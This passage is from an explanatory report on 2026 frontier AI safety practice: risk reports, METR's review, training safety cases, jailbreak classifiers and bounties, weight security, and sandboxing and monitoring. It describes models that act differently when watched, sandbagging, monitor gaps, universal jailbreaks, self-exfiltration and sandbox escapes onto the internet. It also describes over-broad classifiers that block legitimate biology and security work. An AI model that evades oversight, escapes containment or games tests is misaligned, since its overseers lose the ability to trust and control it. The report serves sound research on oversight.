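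**Claim 3: unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.** Anthropic offers four lines of evidence here:

- Experience with its earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experiments with training processes designed adversarially make it somewhat unlikely.
- A review of how the company trained these particular models also makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The alignment assessment, in which staff look for bad behaviour, makes it unlikely.

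None of the four is enough to support "very unlikely" alone, but together they might be if their errors are independent. Models may recognise that they are being tested, which Anthropic argues only partially undermines the alignment assessment. Mowshowitz thinks the problem is probably worse in the case that matters, because a dangerously misaligned model has the most reason to behave well when observed. He also worries that companies tend to train away the problems they know they will measure and leave the rest. Claude's review of the risk assessment, which Anthropic requested and published, includes the same concern.

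**Claim 4 is that expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low.** Anthropic is less confident of this than of claim 3. It relies mostly on its general experience with its models, and Mowshowitz finds this support weak. A model might behave badly when it is confident that nobody is testing it, and that condition is very hard to create in a test. Anthropic lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

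**Claim 5: safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.** Most of the argument concerns use inside the company. Automated monitors review logs of what models have done. Earlier safeguards include isolated environments, code review and filters that block certain actions. Anthropic argues that, for threats it could still reverse, a model would have to reason about its plan so much that the monitors would catch it at least once. It makes a weaker claim about misuse of outside access, that harm is less likely than from internal use and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it.

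Monitors have a mixed record of catching problems. Mowshowitz notes that in one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Missing unintended access is different from missing a model's scheming, but it still lowers confidence that someone would notice the scheming. He adds that monitors may catch a model that deliberately does poor work but would have more trouble with one that doesn't try very hard.

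**Anthropic's Claim 6 is that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.** Mowshowitz disagrees. He argues that if misalignment were pervasive and staff still had not found it, monitoring would already have failed, so it would be odd to rely on it to prevent the harm. Anthropic's claim is modest, so the two positions may not be far apart.

**Claim 7: the threat modelling is sufficient.** The eight pathways have to cover, or at least represent, the ways things could go wrong. This is hard to support with any kind of evidence. Staff designed their defences with these pathways in mind, so success against them is weaker evidence of how the defences would handle a pathway nobody has listed. The threat model also leaves out honest mistakes, such as careless code, however much damage they do.

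**Claim 8: risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.** This claim covers someone tampering with a model on purpose, for example by poisoning its training data.

Anthropic concludes that the claims would support a rating of "very low", the rating it gave in February, but settles on "low" because its uncertainty has grown. Another of the four limitations it lists, that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get bigger, applies to the whole argument. The rating covers only the models that existed in mid-July, including Model 2. It covers the chance that one of them corrupts its successors, but not the successors' own risks.

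### METR's review

On 20 October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

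This agreement is much less reassuring than the shared word "low" suggests. The argument that a model is safe because it can't do catastrophic damage weakens with every improvement in its abilities. By contrast, good monitoring and well-founded trust in a model's aims could in principle carry over to a stronger successor. METR relies mostly on claim 1 of the August argument and the limits of what the models could do, and considerably less on claims 3 and 5. Under its policy, Anthropic can rest such a case heavily on capability limits at first, but expects it to need other support as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

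The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Still, examples in that version that were missing from the public one led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. After Anthropic gave feedback on a draft, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor edits but changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic had conceded part of the criticism in August, when it listed hidden capabilities and models' awareness of tests as reasons it might be wrong.

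METR had once before accepted a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In its review of the February report's section on automated research, METR agreed that the risk was very low but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Evidence from after the model's release persuaded it, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report of the model automating research in a key field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". A company can't use later evidence when deciding whether to release a model, so a correct conclusion in February does little to show that the method would work next time.

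Redactions can also change the meaning of a report. The public version of the August report put the speed-up of Anthropic's research below the threshold of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The two versions are consistent, because Anthropic thought its estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low, but a reader of the public version could not tell how close the judgement was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

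### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases during training

A risk report on a finished model comes too late if the model can do harm during training. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI turned to this earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

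*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of protection that the documentation would cover: training, containment and monitoring. During training, staff and automated tools check the data, adjust the graders, and repair tasks that a model could pass by exploiting a flaw. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. Containment covers the isolated environments in which the model works and the research computers that host them. Staff keep attacking these defences to find weaknesses. They also store records of what the model did in a form that nobody can alter. Monitoring should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible, even if this causes false alarms. The training run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time.

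OpenAI also wants someone from another team to look for holes in the argument and write a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. A plan for pausing all the affected runs must be ready in case staff later discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. Any team that writes about its own work wants a favorable conclusion, and these provisions address that bias. The dissenter and the leaders are still OpenAI employees, though they have separate reasons to object.

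OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability. An engineer can often test a part to destruction and estimate how often it will fail, but a developer in the middle of training does not yet know what the finished model will be able to do. A safety argument that was sound last month may not fit the current model. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and working on a framework to codify them when it published them, so they are best read as what the company thinks developers should do, with some of it under way.

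In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, doubts that auditing safety cases is the right place to start. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the conclusions themselves, competitors could copy methods that work, and everyone could see which investigators were good.

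The August report partly supports her view. There is no agreed test that would refute a claim such as "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". But because the claims were numbered, critics could say which step they rejected and why. A structured argument and better evidence are both worth having, but a developer can produce a structured argument much more quickly and may be tempted to stop there. Mowshowitz warns that a company that only has to convince itself can always do so when enough is at stake.

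### Marginal risk

The arguments so far concern absolute risk. A developer can also argue from marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other developers' models already pose.

Suppose five companies offer models of similar ability. With four of them on the market, the chance that someone uses one to cause a catastrophe is 10% a year. With all five, it is 10.5%. The fifth company's marginal risk is half a percentage point, because almost anyone it turned away could go to one of the other four. If its model were the only one in the world, the risk would be 4%. The company can truthfully say that its release adds 0.5 percentage points of risk or that it poses a 4% risk, depending on what it assumes about the other companies.

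But all five companies can make this calculation correctly at the same time. Each can show that withdrawing its own model would reduce the danger by only half a point. Their marginal risks add up to 2.5 points, while the total risk is 10.5. No company counts the other 8 points, although they would disappear if all five withdrew together.

Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally starts from the same problem. The company's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company may well be unable to avoid the risks posed by the others, but the five companies together, or a government that regulates them all, could avoid them.

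The policy limits how Anthropic can use the argument. The company must say so when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. Where the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. These rules usefully make the reasoning visible, but they leave no one responsible for the 8 points.

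Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the company's broader strategy in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that a company further back has much less influence. If he is right, Anthropic's marginal effect could even be to reduce risk. Its reports may help in this way, since competitors can learn from them. But this benefit is much harder to measure than the half point in the example, and any developer that believes itself more careful than its rivals can claim it.

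One way out would be for each company to make its restraint depend on the others'. Anthropic has adopted such commitments, and aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Mowshowitz found that the February version covered cases where Anthropic has a clear lead over competitors or where competitors have strong safeguards. It did not specify what Anthropic would do if a close rival had weaker safeguards, which he considers the most likely situation.

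## Safeguards on models in public use

Estimates of residual risk depend on how well safeguards work. Deployment safeguards make harm less likely or less severe once people are using a model. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes weaknesses in both methods: medicine and security research depend on much of the same knowledge as attacks, and determined users can get around trained refusals. Developers therefore add protections outside the model, such as automated filters and limits on who may use it.

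### The four layers of ASL-3

In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for four layers of ASL-3 deployment safeguards, each meant to catch misuse that got past the one before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections the company put in place for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including filters that at first covered only biological weapons.

The first layer, access controls, determines which safeguards apply to which customers. The public gets the standard set, while a safety tester or a vetted laboratory may get a looser one. Developers can refuse access to an organisation that fails their checks, but access controls do little to prevent misuse by an unknown person with an ordinary account.

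Real-time classifiers are separate AI models that check the request and the main model's answer as it appears, regardless of who the user is, and stop the answer if it looks dangerous. To build a classifier, Anthropic starts with written rules that sort uses into prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but relevant to a threat. Staff use the rules to generate example conversations of each kind, then train the classifier on them.

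Classifiers have to work quickly and use little computing power because users are waiting, so they miss some dangerous exchanges. Slower monitoring can find these by reviewing conversations afterwards with more computing power, though too late to stop the user from reading the answer. Stored records can also reveal an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic gave this as a reason for keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days.

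Others can still exploit a weakness after a breach is found, so the fourth layer is rapid response. Staff rank a new weakness by severity, generate many variations on it and retrain the classifier to block them, aiming to finish within days to weeks. According to Anthropic's research, this works well against close variants and less well against unfamiliar ones. The company also learns of weaknesses from outsiders it pays to find them, and from firms that watch public forums and black markets.

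These layers are aimed mainly at universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic describes as methods that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. The company reasons that making a biological weapon takes many difficult steps and repeated help over a long time, so one leaked answer is of little use. This argument is persuasive when the attacker is a novice, but less so when the attacker is an expert who lacks one piece of information, or in a cyberattack, where a single working exploit may be enough.

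### Measured performance

A stricter classifier stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests, and a more accurate one usually takes more computation to run. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of their classifiers on 5,000 real conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more refusal in every 260 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

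*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for screening by splitting it into two stages. A probe that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity as it generates text, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final decision combines both scores. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to extract weapons information, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best version of the probe used alone.

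Old attacks are an easy test, so the researchers also paid people to devise new ones, which is known as red-teaming. The testers had to get the model to answer eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a high-risk weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (previous classifiers = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Real requests refused |
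|---|---|---|---|
| Previous classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. If the previous classifiers added about a quarter to the cost of running a model, as the 2025 version did, the new system would add about 1%. The new design explains only part of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, because the previous classifiers, as rebuilt for this study, already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

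The evidence that the new system is harder to get past is weaker. If it were as vulnerable as the previous classifiers, testers would find about 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. At the single classifier's rate, they would find about 1.8 on average, and one or none almost half the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though this took substantial effort.

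In June 2026 Anthropic applied classifiers far more broadly in Claude Fable 5, covering cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier fires, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% figure, but the wider coverage clearly affected many more harmless users.

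An outside partner tested Fable 5 with single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and the model complied with none of them. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make those that remain so slow and costly that staff can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

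### Bug bounties and automated red-teaming

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses, which gives them a reason not to sell or publish what they find. Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge in February 2025 drew 339 participants, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak. Anthropic therefore learned of the classifier's weakness three months before relying on classifiers for ASL-3.

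However, bounties are slow, and their participants may be less capable than a state's attack team. Anthropic therefore set a goal in its safety roadmap to match the combined findings of all its bounty participants with an internal method by 1 January 2027. It announced in October 2026 that it had done so.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares an automated red-teaming system the company built with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The system and the human participants worked on the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers in public use. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months.

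Beating the best of many submissions almost every time is a demanding standard, and the margin is too large to be luck. But the 24 results all come from the same eight questions, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent trials would be. The comparison covered only biological weapons, although the original goal also included chemical ones. Anthropic designed the test and judged the result. In its announcement, it did not explain how it scored submissions or whether its system had information about the classifiers that outsiders lacked, though it plans to publish a fuller account.

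If the result holds up, staff can spend two days looking for weaknesses in a new classifier instead of waiting months for outsiders to report them. But attackers may eventually build similar systems. They could then find weaknesses faster than a company can fix them if it needs days to weeks to retrain its classifiers.

### Releasing a model in stages

In April 2026, classifiers were not ready for Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations that defend important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the programme began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft,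 Nvidia and Google, and added 150 in June, some of them in power, water and healthcare.

A week after that expansion, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, and Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A developer can sell a model widely this way while limiting its most dangerous abilities to users it has vetted.

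Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by October. A vulnerability remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and the total does not show how many mattered. Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The head start was worth having, but it probably improved safety less than one would expect from the number of vulnerabilities found.

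OpenAI also vets cyber defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026. The programme relaxes restrictions on defensive work for people who verify their identity and for companies that apply on behalf of their teams. It can reach small defenders whom an invitation-only scheme would miss. However, verifying someone's identity does not establish what they intend to do.

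### Biologists and security researchers

A safeguard that blocks attackers also blocks people who ask the same questions for good reasons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Security testers look for the same flaws as criminals. If a legitimate user and an attacker send identical requests, no safeguard can distinguish them by the text alone.

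Because attackers are rare, most of the requests a classifier blocks can come from harmless users. Suppose a classifier receives a million requests, ten of them from people planning harm, and blocks nine of those ten. If it refuses 0.05% of all requests, it blocks 500, of which 491 come from harmless users. The overall refusal rate is low, but the refusals fall mostly on people in the few professions whose work resembles an attack.

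Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests, because refining it first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Silicon Canals reported. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The change helped students, patients and clinicians most, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

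Security researchers were in a similar position. Anthropic warns them to expect frequent fallbacks, although Fable 5 can help with routine security tasks. They get a notice when a fallback happens. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on frontier AI development work that lowered the quality of answers without any notice to the user. A hidden safeguard may be harder for an attacker to study, but legitimate users who don't know about it cannot report that it was applied to them by mistake.

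Exemptions address the problem by taking into account who the user is. Under the ASL-3 procedure, Anthropic checks that an organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. It can then exempt the organisation from particular classifier actions while continuing to monitor its use. If staff see possible misuse, they can switch the classifiers back on.

In October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing and its older vetting scheme for security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.1. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individual researchers can apply, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and is open only to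 organisations. The third level is Specialized Access. Higher levels block less but require stricter identity and security checks. Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, whose safeguards permit more biology work.

An exemption removes real-time protection from the requests that could do the most damage. Monitoring remains, but it works only after the model has answered. Someone who steals a vetted user's login also gets the looser safeguards. This is presumably why members with Defense Access must adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys (the passwords that programs use) by 15 December 2026. A malicious employee of a vetted laboratory would pass the organisation's checks. Gaps in coverage can also last a long time, as Anthropic's lapse with contractors' chats showed.

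Members also give up some privacy, because they have to let Anthropic retain their data. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the scheme as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for unfiltered models. A security firm with confidential client data may be unable to agree to that. Exemptions still seem better than blocking everyone or trusting everyone, provided that someone reads the monitoring alerts.

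### Once the weights are public or stolen

These safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Classifiers, logs and account checks are on the company's servers, so anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers without them. They can also leave out the probe that reads the model's internal activity, because it is separate software. The developer cannot see what they do, close their account or send them an improved classifier.

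A model whose weights are published keeps its trained refusals, but they are easy to remove. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, undid a model's safety training. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data may last longer, since it aims to keep the model from learning the dangerous ability at all. However, someone with the weights can supply the missing knowledge later, and a model may work some of it out from harmless material. Developers that publish their weights therefore have to depend mostly on methods whose effectiveness is still unsettled among researchers, according to the Forum.

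## Security: protecting model weights and isolating models under test

Filters and account checks cannot stop someone who has copied a model's weights from misusing it, so developers try to prevent theft of the weights. They also have to keep a model under test from reaching systems it should not. Both tasks depend on restricted networks, limited permissions and detailed logs. But while a thief has to gain access to the company's computers and copy out a very large file, a model under test is already running on those computers with whatever tools staff have given it, and it can do damage without its weights leaving them.

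Protecting weights and isolating models overlap if a model copies its own weights to a computer its developer does not control, which researchers call self-exfiltration. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 critique, objects that Anthropic replaced a policy about "containment", which covered self-exfiltration as well as theft, with one that was only about security. The critique concedes that even the first policy did not really deal with self-exfiltration at ASL-3. The distinction has mattered more since July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

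### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for protection against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. RAND warns that a thief who gets a frontier model's weights can directly exploit the large investments in data, algorithms and computing power that went into training it. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in a summary of the same title that the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack. For each, the researchers estimated which kinds of attacker could carry it out, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. They defined five security levels and recommended preliminary benchmarks for them.

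| Level | Attackers a developer at this level should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs with little skill or money |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is one of their top priorities |

The same agency can appear at both SL4 and SL5, depending on how much it wants the model. A developer may therefore need a higher security level as its models improve, even if its attackers have learned nothing new.

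Developers do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, and that a few might have some SL4 measures. If this one person's estimate is roughly right, most of these companies could not count on stopping a state's hackers.

### How developers guard the weights

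In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of planned ASL-3 security controls. It called the list non-binding and left out sensitive details, but said many of the controls were already in place.

Under the plan, no employee keeps permanent high-level access to the weights. An employee who needs access for a task must give a reason, confirm their identity with a physical security device and get another employee's approval. They then receive temporary access with only the permissions the task requires. Another person must also review changes to the company's production software, since an engineer could otherwise write a program that copies the weights without requesting access. With these rules, one stolen password or one dishonest employee should not be enough to steal the weights. Two employees working together might still succeed, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading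 it properly.

Anthropic also planned to divide its secrets into compartments, with several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role. An attacker who took over one employee's account would then get only what that employee could see. Most researchers need to run a model but don't need a copy of its weights, so the plan included tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. This may be the most useful control, because it reduces the number of people a thief could bribe, trick or impersonate.

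Encryption protects the weights while they are in storage or moving between machines, because a thief who copies an encrypted file also needs the key to use it. OpenAI's governance framework applies encryption to unreleased models in both situations, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Encryption does much less against an attacker who controls the computer running the model, because that computer normally has to decrypt the weights.

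Model weights are large, so limiting how fast data can leave the environments where they are stored gives a developer more time to detect a theft. Anthropic described such limits when it announced ASL-3 in May 2025. For example, if a model's weights took up one terabyte and an attacker could send out one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm, copying the whole model would take a million seconds, or more than 11 days.

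Attackers often get in through software, so Anthropic planned to allow only approved programs on employees' computers and to cut off machines that fell behind on critical updates. Staff would scan outside software packages before anyone could download them, and require a record of where each package came from. The company also planned to buy laptops directly from vetted manufacturers, search its offices for listening devices, and hire outside specialists to simulate attacks by insiders and through compromised suppliers.

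Some controls are meant to detect attacks already under way. Anthropic planned to set out decoys, including fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an alert from one is much less likely to be a false alarm than an alert about unusual activity on a busy system. However, an insider who knows which files are fake can avoid them. The company also planned to collect its security logs in one place, run automated checks on them, and have staff review access to the weights by hand. Logs help investigators reconstruct a theft, but they prevent one only if somebody reacts before the copying is finished.

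### The insiders ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic changed the scope of its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A revised footnote in Anthropic's policy excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

The new wording removed two conditions. The standard no longer covers an expert engineer who decides to sell the weights for money with no state involved, or a junior employee with no unusual skill whom a foreign intelligence service is blackmailing.

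Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it seems more than minor, because employees with technical knowledge and access are among the people best placed to steal a model, and RAND's SL3 includes insider threats. Anthropic also narrowed the standard in the month it first had to comply, which raises the suspicion that it could not meet the original. If so, it would have been better to say which requirement it could not meet and when it expected to meet it.

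Still, the change has some merit. Stopping a determined expert with legitimate access is very difficult, and a company that claimed to do so in its standard without good evidence would mislead people. Despite the exclusion, approval by several people, compartments and the insider-threat programme in Anthropic's 2024 plan all make stealing model weights harder for such employees. OpenAI also lists an insider-risk programme among its defences. A company can run such a programme without being able to say which insiders it would stop, but Anthropic's footnote at least identifies those it does not claim to stop.

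### Why one company cannot reach SL5

Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. A state that makes a theft a top priority can work on it for years, recruit or threaten employees, and tamper with equipment before the company receives it. A private company cannot investigate its staff the way an intelligence service can, and it usually does not know which attacks a foreign government is planning.

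This judgement is relevant to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to separate its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives one of RAND's security levels as an example of a measure that Anthropic thinks makes sense only if other companies match it.

If a company cannot reach SL5 without government help, it would need that help even if it had no competitors, and the sensible response is to tell the government what it needs. If a company could reach a high level but would lose ground to competitors by doing so, the solution is a common standard that binds them too.

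The case for a common security standard is fairly strong. Suppose three companies have models of similar ability, protected at SL4, SL3 and SL2. A state that wants such a model will probably steal the one protected at SL2. The SL4 company's extra spending protects its own secrets but hardly changes whether the state gets a capable model. The argument is weaker when one company is well ahead, because its model has no close substitute. Theft of that model would also matter most, so the leading company has more reason to improve its security whatever the others do.

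Others are trying to make SL5 achievable. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes an SL5 Task Force developing prototypes and working towards a standard companies could adopt, and a separate laboratory designing highly secure computing clusters. It adds that security teams at AI companies want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development. It also notes that most known frontier models from China have openly available weights, so theft is not an issue for them. For a Western developer, the benefit of preventing theft depends partly on how far ahead its models are of those anyone can download.

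Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first model's answers. Distillation usually produces a weaker model than stealing the weights would, but it is much easier to attempt because an ordinary customer account is enough. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for distillation after release, and can combine evidence from several accounts, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

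### Isolating a model during training

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), published eighteen months before the Hugging Face incident, argued that testing before release comes too late for some dangers. An AI agent used inside a company could try to sabotage research, copy out its own weights or win over human supporters, and some of this could happen during training. METR pointed out that people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

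After the incident, OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Under requirements OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, code written by a model must run in a more strongly isolated sandbox, as must any software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. The company also arranged its networks so that a single broken control should not let a model reach the internet or another internal network. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced accounts' permanent permissions.

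Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI went further in October and ended internet access for frontier models during training. According to 日本時事新聞, training now takes place inside three boundaries: a sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the sandbox from the physical computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster cuts it off from the internet.

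OpenAI used its strongest models to attack these boundaries. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found weaknesses at several layers. The environment will later have to hold more capable models, which may get through boundaries that resisted the current ones, so OpenAI has to repeat the exercise with each generation.

Isolation also slows research. In the week after OpenAI imposed its strictest rules on Astra, its model with possibly critical hacking ability, the number of graphics processors assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Astra-class models' share of the total therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. Total computing use barely changed,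 so the company slowed work on its most dangerous model while expanding other research. Such rules are probably easier to accept inside a company that can move computing power to other work, but the reason for them is weaker if the other models are nearly as capable.

### Monitoring, and how long it takes to stop a model

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of frontier models and on the largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. By August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any tool use by Astra. By November, the company said it monitored everything its frontier models generated in research.

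The monitoring works in layers because inspecting everything closely would cost too much. In the system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes similar to the one in Anthropic's newer classifiers run at every step. Anything suspicious goes to another AI model for review. An investigative agent can then look further, followed by a fuller automated investigation and finally a human response. The later layers check the model's actions, any written reasoning and the whole course of a task for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

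OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate output, though the figure varies greatly between kinds of work. This is a considerable expense, and a company under pressure might be tempted to reduce it by checking less. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, eWeek expects such costs to squeeze profit margins and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models.

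In August OpenAI also set time limits. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it was a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that the alarm was false. Without it, staff who are unsure would be inclined to let an expensive training run continue while they investigate.

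On 20 September, an agent in a training sandbox reached the public internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

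Detection therefore worked well, but stopping the activity did not. If this alert had the highest priority, as an alert about unauthorised internet access presumably should, staff exceeded the 30-minute limit by about two hours. OpenAI halted work on its most capable models while it investigated and added blocks at two independent layers.

The company has since described a faster way to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. This can take up to 35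 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them on every request. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay.

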